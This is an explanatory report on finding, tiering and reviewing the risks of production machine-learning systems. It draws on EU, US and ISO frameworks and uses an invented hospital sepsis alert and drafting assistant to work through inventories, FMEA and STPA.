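# Managing the risks of machine-learning systems in production: finding them, ranking them and reporting them to human reviewers

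## Machine-learning systems in use, their risks and the people who review them

Machine learning produces software that derives its behaviour from examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Banks use machine-learning models to approve loans and spot fraud, hospitals use them to flag patients whose condition may be worsening, and many organisations run language models that answer customers or carry out multi-step tasks. When these models run on live data, their errors affect people. Risk management means finding out what could go wrong, estimating how likely and how serious it would be, reducing the risk, and deciding whether what remains is acceptable. That last decision falls to reviewers, the people or bodies that judge a system's risks and can approve, restrict or stop it, or advise those who can.

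### Model and system

Reviewers have to judge a whole system, of which the learned model is one part. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as a function whose parameters come from data. The system around it includes the data sources, the software that prepares the data and runs the model, the application that receives the predictions, and the people and procedures that act on them. The system becomes a production system once it works on live data and its outputs affect users, other software or an organisation's decisions. The model is usually a small part of the system, and much of the operational risk comes from data dependencies, configuration, feedback loops and whatever uses the output.

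A hypothetical hospital illustrates the difference. Its sepsis alert system reads every inpatient's vital signs and laboratory results and warns ward staff when the model's score passes a threshold. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and delaying treatment increases the risk of death. Of the 2,000 patients admitted each month, 100 develop sepsis. The system raises 300 alerts, of which 70 are correct and 230 are false alarms, and it misses the other 30 cases. A test of the model would therefore show that it catches 70% of sepsis cases and that 23% of its alerts are correct.

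Staff act on 90% of the alerts. If the alerts they don't act on are much like the rest, they respond to 63 of the 70 correct ones. This means 37 of the 100 patients with sepsis get no benefit from the system, compared with the 30 expected from the model's figures alone. Testing the model would not reveal the extra seven, because the cause is on the ward, where staff may have got used to discounting alerts after so many false ones. The real benefit of the alert also depends on how many of the 70 a doctor would have recognised anyway, which the model's figures don't measure.

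Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers. The faults in the right-hand column are invented, like the hospital.

| Layer | What it contains | A possible fault in the invented hospital alert |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Intake, checking, joining and transformation of data before the model runs | A laboratory changes its units and every value arrives ten times too low |
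| Inference | The path from prepared input to output, including the choice of model version | An old version keeps running after an update |
| Agentic | Planning, memory and use of tools, in systems where a generative model acts in several steps | None, since the alert has no such layer |
| Serving infrastructure | Computing, network and storage | Scores arrive an hour late when the servers are busy |
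| Application and business | The workflow that uses the outputs | Alerts go to the pager of a nurse whose shift has ended |

Most of these faults would not trigger an error message. Operators of ordinary software monitor its availability, response time and error rate, but an ML system can do well on all three while its predictions get worse. A model computes a score from any input in the right format, and the score alone doesn't show whether it is right. The invented hospital's dashboard could show every server running and every patient scored on a night when the scores were meaningless. Staff would be unlikely to catch the problem either, because they wouldn't notice missing alerts.

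There is little evidence that tools for catching such silent failures work. Naveed and colleagues reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found none that monitored an entire production system; most of the effort goes into the inference layer. Of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production. An organisation that relies on a purchased monitor to detect silent failures is therefore, in most cases, using a tool that has not been publicly shown to work in production.

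### From hazard to harm

Safety engineers define harm as injury or damage to a person's health, safety, rights or property, or a loss to an organisation. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the probability that a harm occurs combined with its severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation applies its safeguards.

A sequence of events usually connects a hazard to a harm, and it helps to write the sequence out. In the invented hospital, the hazard is that the feed carrying laboratory results can stop without anyone noticing. One night it stops, and the software fills in a normal value for every missing lactate result (lactate is a substance in the blood that often rises in sepsis). A patient in the early stages of sepsis now has a score below the threshold, and the nurses, who have come to rely on the alert, see no reason to look more closely. Safety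 engineers call this a hazardous situation, meaning that someone is exposed to the hazard but nothing irreversible has happened yet. The harm comes when antibiotics start hours late and the patient's kidneys fail.

The chain from failed feed to kidney failure can break at any point. The feed may fail on a night when nobody on the wards has sepsis, or a doctor may recognise the illness without help. The risk therefore depends on the probability of the whole chain occurring, which is lower than the probability of the feed failing. Teams that use the probability of a failed feed instead will overstate the risk, sometimes by a lot.

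Suppose the hospital then adds a check that alerts the IT desk whenever no laboratory results arrive for fifteen minutes. This reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, because the desk may be slow to respond and the check would miss a feed that kept sending yesterday's values. The risk that remains is called the residual risk, and a reviewer has to accept or refuse it.

### The risk management cycle in prEN 18228

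Many standards arrange this work into a cycle. The most detailed one written for AI under European law is CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), which is still a draft (prEN 18228). The joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, wrote it at the European Commission's request to support the EU's AI Act. The committee started from product-safety practice and took some terms from ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices. The draft is mainly for providers, meaning organisations that develop an AI system, or have one developed, and then sell it or put it into service under their own name. A hospital that built its own alert would be a provider, while one that bought the alert would be a deployer.

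The clauses of the draft run in this order:

1. Acceptability criteria. Management sets rules in advance for which residual risks it may accept, one set for single risks and another for the total.
2. A risk management plan, along with a file that collects the records of everything that follows.
3. Risk identification. The provider starts from the system's intended purpose and its reasonably foreseeable misuse, then examines the characteristics of the system that bear on risk, and from there works out hazards, scenarios and hazardous situations. Misuse here need not be deliberate. Nurses who take the absence of an alert as proof that a patient is well would count.
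4. Risk estimation, which puts a probability and a severity on each harm.
5. Risk evaluation, which compares those estimates with the criteria from the first step.
6. Testing, to a written plan and in some cases under real-world conditions.
7. Risk control. The provider chooses safeguards by a hierarchy (in product safety, a change of design usually ranks above an added protection, and both rank above a warning), verifies that they work, and evaluates the residual risk of each.
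8. Evaluation of the overall residual risk.
9. A risk management review. In ISO 14971 the corresponding step is a check, before release, that the team has carried out its plan.
10. Pre-market and post-market activities, in which the provider collects information about the system, reviews it and acts on it.

The draft describes a continuous and iterative process that lasts as long as the system does, so a finding after release can send the provider back to identification or estimation. The provider still sets the criteria before seeing results, because a team that already knows its system misses 30 cases in 100 has an incentive to set the limit at 35. The provider also assesses overall risk in a separate step, because risks add up. A failed feed, an outdated model version and a misdirected pager may each be acceptable alone but together make the alert unacceptable.

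The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including damage to property or the environment that can affect them. It excludes risks to the organisation itself. For the hypothetical hospital, it covers a late diagnosis but not the lawsuit that follows it. It covers staff time spent on 230 false alarms only to the extent that this keeps nurses from other patients.

The text also sets no acceptable level of risk. Providers must establish objective criteria, but they decide what those criteria allow, so two providers could follow every clause and reach opposite decisions about the same 30 missed cases. Compliance would show that a provider had weighed its risks methodically, but reviewers would still have to judge whether it had weighed them well.

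### Status of the draft

prEN 18228 is not yet a European Standard, and a warning on its cover forbids anyone to refer to it as one. According to the catalogue entry iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, the draft went to enquiry, the stage of public comment, on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for 30 March 2027. National bodies collect the comments, each on its own schedule. The Finnish period closed on 9 July, as SFS's *Ehdotuksen tiedot* (2026) records, while DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 November as the end of the German one.

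It is hard to predict how much the text will change. Under CEN's procedure, the committee can propose to go straight to publication, send an amended draft to a formal vote, or hold a second enquiry if the technical changes are important. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional and temporary shortcut for the AI standards. If a positive enquiry lets the committee skip the vote, the committee leaves the comments for the next version. The May text could therefore become the first edition nearly unchanged, with its known faults.

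Once published, the standard would have no legal effect until the EU cited it in its Official Journal. According to the European Commission, authorities then presume that a system built to the standard meets the corresponding requirements of the law, and they bear the burden of proving otherwise. The EU has already cited a companion standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026. Digital Policy Alert dates the citation to 14 October 2026, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first standard published in support of the AI Act.

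### The NIST and ISO frameworks

In the United States the usual reference is the *AI Risk Management Framework*, a voluntary document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It groups the work under four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability; Map covers a system's context and what could go wrong in it; Measure covers analysis and testing; Manage covers setting priorities and acting on them. Most of the European steps fit somewhere in these four functions, but the American framework is less strict about order. It also covers risks to organisations, such as the hospital's lawsuit, and to society, as well as to individuals.

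NIST released version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, added a profile for generative AI in July 2024, and is now revising the main text. On its site, NIST cites the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 as one reason for the revision. The plan includes an instruction to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. This instruction affects the subjects the framework mentions but not its four functions. Version 1.0 remains the current version until the revision is published.

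ISO 31000:2018, a general guideline for organisations of any kind, instead defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be a gain or a loss. A hospital using this definition would count harm to a patient because safe care is one of its aims, alongside its budget and reputation. ISO/IEC 23894:2023 applies the same approach to AI. A harm that falls on people outside the organisation and has little effect on its objectives may rank low under ISO 31000 but high under prEN 18228. The European draft has an annex on ISO 31000, and an organisation that already uses ISO 31000 would do well to check which definition its existing risk scores use.

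ISO/IEC 42001:2023 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and internal checks that an organisation applies across all its AI work. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists it as the published version in July 2026, together with ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify these management systems. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 does not show that a particular model is safe or establish compliance with the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the standard's goals and definitions do not align with the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission asked for a separate European standard.

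### Reviewers and output checkers

All of these frameworks rely on human judgement, but "human review" can mean two different jobs. An output checker examines individual outputs, before or after they take effect. In the invented hospital, this is the nurse or doctor who receives an alert and decides whether to act on it, which happens 300 times a month across the wards. A reviewer judges whether the system as a whole should run, on which wards, with what threshold, and under what conditions it should stop.

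Reviewers differ in what they can decide. An internal approval committee decides whether a system can go live and under what conditions. Independent validators test the developers' claims and report what they find, and in some organisations they can also block a release. Auditors check whether the organisation followed its own rules and whether its safeguards work as described, but they usually don't rule on the system itself. Regulators apply the law and, depending on their powers, can demand evidence, order changes or take a system off the market.

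Supervisors treat human control of a system's outputs separately from independent review. The framework that the OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks, wrote for its examiners covers human-in-the-loop controls (broadly, a person must approve an output) and human-on-the-loop controls (a person watches and can step in) in one part, and internal audit and independent challenge in another. For developers of the most capable general-purpose models, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a company must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Reviewers' work falls mainly under oversight and assurance. The people who own a risk run the activity that creates it, so they are poorly placed to be the only judges of whether it is acceptable.

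Confusing the two jobs leaves gaps, because someone who checks outputs sees only what the system produces. The nurses in the invented hospital see all 230 false alarms but get no alert for the 30 missed patients, and no single nurse could tell that a laboratory feed had stopped. They can overrule an alert but cannot change the threshold. A committee can change it for every ward, but cannot help with a patient's immediate care.

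The people who check a system's outputs are also part of the production system, so reviewers have to judge how well the checking works. If clinicians check every alert but act on 90% of both the correct and the false ones, their checking stops 23 of the 230 false alarms and seven of the 70 correct alerts. That may be acceptable if acting on an alert means a two-minute bedside examination, but much less so if it means a course of antibiotics. A committee would need to know which action follows an alert before it counted the clinicians as a safeguard.

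## Listing the systems and deciding how much review each one needs

Reviewers can only judge the systems they know about, so the work starts with an inventory of every production system the organisation runs or is building. The organisation then gives each system a risk tier, which sets how much review it gets. Tiers exist because reviewers have limited time, and a committee that spends its morning on a tool for meeting notes has less time for a system that affects patients.

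### What an inventory entry holds

Banks commonly keep lists of their models, and their supervisors have written detailed advice on these inventories. The main US text is the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three banking agencies issued together in April 2026 as SR 26-2. It describes an effective inventory as one with enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all the models together, but it doesn't list the fields an inventory should contain.

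The framework that the OCC wrote for its examiners is more specific. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, a bank may document what a system is and is not designed to do, who or what may invoke it, which data and systems it may access, what actions it could take, and when a person should review or suspend it. The inventory can link these limits to an owner, to the system's origin and to plans for monitoring it and for working without it. An entry for the invented hospital's sepsis alert might look like this:

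| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Warn ward staff that an inpatient may be developing sepsis |
| Forbidden uses | Ruling sepsis out; deciding who can leave a monitored bed |
| Owner | The deputy medical director, by name, with authority to switch the alert off |
| Data | Vital signs; laboratory results, from a feed shared with a kidney-injury warning |
| Permissions | Reads patient records and sends pager messages; cannot order tests or drugs |
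| Suppliers | The companies behind the laboratory software and the pagers, with a contact at each and a rule for announcing changes |
| Suspension | Staff switch the alert off if laboratory results stop arriving |

Each system's entry should name one person as its owner. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* proposes asking whether a bank could name the individual accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes without calling around to find out. The entry should also list forbidden uses, so reviewers can compare them with what staff actually do. It should list permissions separately from purpose, since a system can often access more than its purpose requires.

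An organization is still responsible for a model it buys from a supplier. SR 26-2 treats it as sound practice for a bank to understand a purchased model's design, development data and performance, even though the supplier may withhold the code, the data or the method. If the model's entry records what the supplier has refused to disclose, reviewers can see where they will have to rely on their own tests.

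### Unlisted systems and unannounced changes

Some systems never reach the inventory. The American Banker article mentions browser extensions, personal accounts on work devices, and consumer tools that staff use outside the company network. Most institutions already forbid unapproved tools, but the article argues that governance requires auditable evidence that people follow the ban. An organisation can look for it by comparing the inventory with purchase records, expense claims and network logs. Those checks can still miss a language model that a supplier adds to software the organisation already owns, because there is no new purchase.

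A narrow definition of "model" also keeps systems off the list. SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules not based on such theories. A bank that listed only models in this sense would omit a short script that approves refunds, even though the script could lose the bank a lot of money.

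Changes of use are harder to catch, because the listed system stays the same. Suppose bed managers in the invented hospital discover they can see every patient's sepsis score, and start moving patients with low scores out of monitored beds. No technical check would detect the change, because the code, the data and the threshold are the same as before. But the 30 patients a month whose sepsis the alert misses have low scores, so they could now lose a monitored bed as well as getting no warning from the system.

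SR 26-2 warns that using a model beyond its intended purpose adds uncertainty and risk, and recommends analyzing the new use further and reassessing the existing controls. That advice helps only if someone reports the new use. The owner can make this more likely by checking who opens the scores and asking users, at fixed intervals, what they do with them. Asking whether "anything has changed" would probably not have helped here, since the bed managers may not think of themselves as users of the alert.

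### Tiering by materiality: SR 26-2

SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, the guidance that had shaped how US banks oversee models since 2011. Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies revised model risk* reports a wide view that the 2011 text was too prescriptive, yet unclear in key areas. The agencies expect the new version to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It contains no formula and no fixed number of tiers, and builds up the level of risk from a few concepts:

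- Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its assumptions, its complexity, the quality of its inputs and the limits of its data.
- Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. A bank can sometimes measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects.
- Purpose is a judgement about what the model is for. A model that helps meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk generally counts as riskier than one that does neither.
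- Materiality combines exposure and purpose.

A model's overall risk depends on both its inherent risk and its materiality. A crude model that sets the price of every mortgage could therefore need more scrutiny than a complicated one that forecasts demand for office supplies. If a bank considers a model immaterial, it may simply identify the model, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. More material models warrant closer and more rigorous oversight, including what bankers call effective challenge, which is critical analysis by experts who are independent and influential enough to get a model changed.

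The guidance also recommends assessing aggregate risk, which arises when models depend on one another or share data, assumptions or methods. In the invented hospital, the sepsis alert and the kidney-injury warning use the same laboratory feed. A team that tiers them separately might rate a failure of that feed as a moderate problem for each, assuming the other warning would still be running. In fact, both would fail at once, possibly for the same patient. A reviewer would notice the shared feed in the inventory's data field.

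Organisations outside banking should be careful about adopting the scheme unchanged, because SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences. A late sepsis diagnosis would count only for the money lost to a claim or a fine. A hospital would have to measure exposure by how many patients are affected and what happens to them.

### Tiering by consequence and agency: the OCC's examiner framework

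The OCC issued its framework in November 2026 as Bulletin 2026-54. The title refers to "Super Intelligence", a recent presidential order's term for everything US law had called artificial intelligence, so the document covers ordinary tools as well as advanced ones. The OCC suggests that banks may classify a use by its potential consequences, the transfer of agency (roughly, how far the system acts in a person's place) and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication.

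The OCC gives the example of a simple rules-based agent with authority to initiate transactions and a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. The agent could present the greater risk, because it can move money before anyone reviews the transaction, while a draft does no harm until a person reads and uses it. Both systems would probably fall outside SR 26-2, the agent if it only follows fixed rules and the drafting model because the guidance excludes generative AI.

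Morrison Foerster lists further factors, including whether a decision can be reversed, how it affects customers, how sensitive the data is, what the system has permission to do and how it is linked to other systems. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after a material change. For uses with more serious consequences, the OCC suggests tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger arrangements for handling failure. The document also includes example tiers, which banks need not adopt.

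The consequences of a system's errors are a better starting point than its complexity for deciding how much review it needs. Complexity makes a system harder to test, so it affects what kind of reviewer is needed, but it is a poor guide to how much harm an error would do. An organisation that lowers a system's review tier because a person checks its outputs is relying on a safeguard that nobody has examined yet. Some errors, such as the sepsis alert's missed cases, never reach that person. It is safer to set the tier as if human oversight might fail, and use the review to find out how much it helps.

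### Tiering by law: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies AI systems by legal category. It prohibits some practices, imposes many duties on "high-risk" systems, requires disclosure for some others, and adds no class-specific duties for the rest. A system can fall under both the high-risk and the disclosure rules. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose and on two annexes. Annex I lists product laws, including the one for medical devices, and Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring and policing.

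The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties. The law firm Cooley says the Annex III duties were delayed mainly because the technical standards that providers need to show compliance were late. The table lists Cooley's dates.

| Class | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | AI that generates child sexual abuse material | 2 February 2025 for the original list; 2 December 2026 for this example and for sexual images of real people without their consent |
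| High-risk, Annex III | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk, Annex I | AI in medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |
| Disclosure duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | 2 August 2026; older systems had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content |
| Everything else | Spam filters | No duties specific to the class |

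For high-risk systems, Article 9 of the Act requires the provider to set up, document and maintain a risk management system throughout the AI system's life. The provider must identify, estimate and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the residual risk is acceptable. The draft standard prEN 18228 sets out this duty as a cycle of clauses.

EU medical device law generally requires an outside assessment of software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and the AI Act classes medical devices that need one as high-risk. A sepsis alert that a company sells to hospitals would therefore usually be high-risk, with duties from August 2028. It is less clear whether an alert that a hospital builds only for its own wards would be high-risk, because separate device rules apply. According to Cooley, if a type of system is lawfully on the market before the deadline, further units are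 exempt from the new duties until the design changes significantly, and providers of systems meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

A provider can avoid the stricter rules for high-risk systems if it judges that its Annex III system is not high-risk, for example because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission had proposed dropping the requirement to register such systems in the EU's database, but the Parliament and the Council kept it in a simplified form. The database therefore publicly lists these systems, so regulators can check it for wrong classifications.

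Using a system for a new purpose can also change an organisation's legal role. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, someone who gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties, including risk management under Article 9. An employer that bought a general chatbot and began using it to rank job applicants could become its provider without writing any code.

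The legal classes are too broad to serve as an organisation's only tiers. High-risk systems under the AI Act range from exam-marking software to AI in medical devices, so an organisation that has several still has to decide which to examine first. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes a similar problem with credit ratings before the financial crisis, when investors and regulators treated everything rated AAA as low risk, whether it was corporate debt or a complex security built from slices of other mortgage securities.

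### What binds, and the gap for generative AI

Of these three approaches, only the AI Act is binding law. SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies say that non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. However, a footnote says they can still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. The OCC's framework is even weaker. Morrison Foerster notes that it creates no supervisory expectations for banks, though it shows them what examiners may consider.

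SR 26-2 also excludes generative and agentic AI, such as a bank's customer-service chatbot, which the agencies call novel and rapidly evolving. It still covers other machine-learning models, such as those used for credit scoring. The American Banker article accepts that the old guidance fitted language models badly, but criticizes the agencies for removing it without replacing it. Its author expects examiners to keep asking how a bank monitors and challenges these systems. The author also points out that several agents working in one process can pass errors to each other, a problem that rules written for single models never addressed.

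The agencies answer that banks still have obligations. In the guidance, they tell banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to choose controls for anything it leaves out. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, likewise said that she expected other practices to support the adoption of generative and agentic AI. She also acknowledged that regulators should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future" (ABA Banking Journal, 2026).

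This reply settles who is responsible, but it doesn't define adequate testing, and banks disagree about that. In *Do banks still need to validate GenAI models?*, the head of AI at a large global bank dismisses the idea of validating Microsoft's Copilot, arguing that nobody can validate a foundation model (a large general model that other products build on). Others in the industry think that generative models can be validated. Even if a bank can't validate the foundation model in general, it can still test how well a tool built on it performs one defined task.

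According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies promised in April to publish a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, lists no such request. The November framework partly fills the gap, since the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic systems than to older models, but it is written for examiners. According to Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, the umbrella group for the state agencies that supervise about 79% of US banks has also published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use.

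In December 2026, India's central bank issued principles for managing model risk, described in EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026). They cover AI and machine-learning models as well as systems from outside suppliers, and apply to institutions as small as rural co-operative banks. A model's tier should reflect its materiality and complexity, its potential effects on consumers and the institution, and any regulatory considerations. The board's risk management committee should approve models in the highest tier. Institutions should review tiers at least once a year and arrange independent validation even when a supplier has provided its own. Like SR 26-2, the principles are guidance, but SR 26-2 leaves each bank to decide who should approve a high-risk model. An annual review gives an organisation a chance to find changes of use that nobody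 reported.

### Two systems under the same factors

Suppose the hospital in our example uses three tiers. Tier 1 systems need independent validation and approval by the full committee, tier 2 systems need a shorter review by one specialist and a committee member, and tier 3 systems need only an inventory entry and a yearly check. Besides the sepsis alert, the hospital has a drafting assistant, which is a purchased language model that helps office staff write policies and meeting notes.

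| Factor | Sepsis alert | Drafting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence of an error | Late treatment, organ failure or death | A badly worded memo |
| Exposure | 2,000 inpatients a month | Office staff |
| Reversibility | Often none | Someone corrects the text |
| Transfer of agency | Moderate: staff decide, but many rely on the alert | Low: staff choose what to keep |
| Human oversight | None for the 30 missed patients | The writer reads every draft |
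| Data and permissions | Reads patient records, sends pager messages | No patient records, cannot send anything |
| Technical complexity | Modest | High |
| Tier | 1 | 3 |

The hospital sets each system's minimum tier by the potential consequence of an error. If it averaged the factors instead, the alert's modest complexity would partly offset the possibility of a death, and the assistant would rise in the ranking merely because it is hard to understand. But almost anything in a hospital can contribute to a death somehow, so the committee also has to ask how directly an error would lead to harm. Otherwise, nearly every system would end up in tier 1. Ranking the separate risks within each system is a later, more detailed task.

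Now suppose that doctors start pasting patient notes into the assistant to draft discharge letters, which list the medicines a patient should take and go to the patient and their family doctor. They produce 1,000 letters a month. If one letter in a hundred contains a wrong dose, and the doctors who sign the letters catch eight of the ten errors, two patients a month go home with wrong instructions. The software is still the same, but it now handles sensitive data and its errors can injure people. The hospital moves it to tier 2, reasoning that a doctor reads each letter before it is sent and a pharmacist may catch what the doctor misses.

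A few months later the IT department connects the assistant to the hospital's mail system, so that letters go out as soon as the assistant finishes them. Doctors can still read the letters afterwards, but all ten wrong doses now go out each month, five times as many as before. The model's error rate has not changed, and the increase comes entirely from the new permission to send letters before a doctor reads them. This puts the assistant in tier 1, alongside the sepsis alert.

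The IT department may have seen the connection as a routine change to a low-risk office tool. The hospital would catch it in time only if any change to a system's listed purpose, data or permissions automatically triggered a reassessment of its tier before the change took effect.

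## Finding the risks

A system's tier sets how much review it gets, but reviewers can only weigh risks that someone has written down. The team behind the system therefore has to search for risks before rating them. Safety engineers have two established procedures for this. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start from the parts of a system and work out what happens when each one fails. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start from the losses people want to avoid and work back to the decisions that could cause them.

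### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Both procedures need a written account of what the system is for. The European draft from CEN-CENELEC defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, technical documentation, and sales and promotional material. Careless marketing claims can therefore broaden the intended purpose. If a company sold the invented sepsis alert with a leaflet promising protection "on every ward", the intended purpose would include use on the maternity ward, even if the developers had never tested the model on a pregnant patient.

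Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside that purpose that can result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The bed managers who moved low-scoring patients out of monitored beds are an example of predictable human behaviour. If a bed-planning program read the same scores and reassigned beds overnight, the misuse would result from interaction between systems, without any person deciding on it.

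*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) also recommends describing the operating conditions under which a system should behave properly, an idea taken from automated driving. For the invented alert, these might be adults on general wards, vital signs taken at least every four hours, and laboratory results less than a day old. The team can then ask what happens when a condition isn't met, such as on a ward that takes vital signs every eight hours. Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models lack such limits and have too many possible uses, and so too many risks, for anyone to assess. The hospital can avoid this problem with its drafting assistant by assessing one use at a time, such as discharge letters.

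### FMEA on the sepsis alert

FMEA dates from the 1940s, when engineers used it on military equipment. A team fills in a table, usually in this order:

1. List the components and what each one should do.
2. For each component, write down the ways it could fail to do that. It might produce nothing, produce the wrong value, act late or send its output to the wrong place.
3. Trace each failure back to its likely causes.
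4. Trace it forward to its effect, as far as the patient.
5. Record any safeguard already in place.
6. Rate each row. The usual score is the risk priority number, which multiplies three ratings.

Five rows for the invented hospital might look like this:

| Component | Failure | Cause | Effect | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory feed | No results arrive | An expired password | The software fills in normal values; patients with sepsis score too low and get treatment late | A check alerts the IT desk after fifteen minutes without results |
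| Laboratory feed | Yesterday's results arrive again | A restart resends an old file | Scores lag a day behind the patient; treatment starts late | None, because the check sees results arriving |
| Data preparation | Lactate values are ten times too low | The laboratory changes its units | Scores are too low; treatment starts late | The supplier has to announce changes |
| Model | A withdrawn version keeps running | An update fails on one server | Some wards get less accurate alerts | The log records the version, but nobody reads it |
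| Pager | The alert reaches a nurse who has gone home | The rota is out of date | Nobody sees the alert | None |

The last column is often the most useful. The hospital has a safeguard against an empty feed but none against a feed that repeats earlier values, and a team that had written only "the feed fails" would have missed the difference. In both cases, the model scores patients on laboratory values that aren't current and nobody on the ward notices, so the team can record them as a single risk, R1 (a laboratory data feed that fails unnoticed).

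Some entries in that column are weaker than they look. A supplier's promise to announce changes protects patients only if someone at the hospital reads the announcement and knows which systems use the results. In the effect column, teams also tend to stop at describing the software, as in "Scores are wrong", but a reviewer needs to know what happens to the patient.

Khlaaf objects to using FMEA on AI at all. Engineers designed it for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random and at measurable rates. Software fails because of its design, so it fails every time the same conditions occur, and listing component failures does little to reveal design flaws. It also misses failures of the whole system that occur even when each part works. The objection is strong for the model, which has no natural list of ways to break, but weaker for passwords, servers and pagers, which do fail one at a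 time and cause much of the operational trouble in production.

### STPA on the sepsis alert

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s. In this theory, people and machines control a process by making decisions that keep it within safe limits, and accidents happen when that control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to machine learning in a guideline called PHASE, which keeps the same four steps.

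**Losses and hazards.** The analysts ask what each stakeholder values and could lose. PHASE suggests listing four to six losses, and never more than ten. For the invented hospital, these could be a patient's life or health, staff time, patients' privacy and the staff's trust in the alert. The analysts then name two to six hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when conditions are bad enough, so a failed laboratory feed is a cause rather than a hazard. One hazard for the hospital is that a patient with sepsis goes untreated although the signs are in the record. Another is that staff believe the alert is monitoring a patient when it isn't.

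**The control structure.** The analysts draw who or what controls what, and what information comes back. PHASE recommends starting with three or four controllers. A first version for the hospital has three:

- The approval committee sets the alert's threshold and chooses the wards. It gets back a monthly count of alerts.
- The alert warns ward staff. It gets vital signs and laboratory results.
- Ward staff examine and treat the patient. They get the alert, their own observations and the results of any tests they order.

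A hospital's rules can change who controls whom in the diagram. When Rismani and colleagues analysed a real sepsis warning system, they drew one version with the doctors above the software, since they could ignore its warnings. They drew another with the software above the doctors, because a hospital might require them to use it, and a model meant only to advise can then control their decisions in practice.

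**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts consider four ways each arrow in the diagram could be unsafe. The table shows this analysis for two arrows at the invented hospital.

| Type | The alert warns staff | Staff examine and treat |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | No warning, though the patient has sepsis | Nobody responds to a correct alert |
| Provided wrongly | A warning for a patient without sepsis | Antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them |
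| Wrong time or order | The warning comes an hour late | The examination waits for the morning round |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The alert keeps paging after staff have responded | Antibiotics continue after tests have ruled out sepsis |

A full entry also names the circumstances. "Nobody responds to a correct alert" becomes more useful when the analysts add "on a night shift that has already had six false alarms".

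**Loss scenarios.** The last step is to explain why an unsafe action could happen. In an article published by the computing association USENIX, Google's reliability engineers consider four possible causes: the controller may behave wrongly, it may get wrong feedback or none, its instruction may never arrive, or the process it controls may not respond properly.

R2 is the risk that staff stop acting on alerts. About 77% of the hospital's alerts are false, so nurses learn from experience that an alert usually means nothing. They rarely find out which of the alerts they ignored were correct, because the patient may deteriorate on another shift or in intensive care. The committee doesn't find out either, because it counts how many alerts go out each month but not how many lead to an examination. The 90% response rate comes from a single audit. If it fell to 60%, the committee would still count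 300 alerts a month, but staff would act on only 42 of the 70 correct ones, and 58 of the 100 patients with sepsis would get no benefit from the system.

An FMEA could have listed "nurse ignores the alert" as a failure, but the obvious cause to enter would be human error, and the obvious safeguard would be more training. The control diagram links the ignored alert to a threshold that produces 230 false alarms a month and to a committee that cannot see the consequences.

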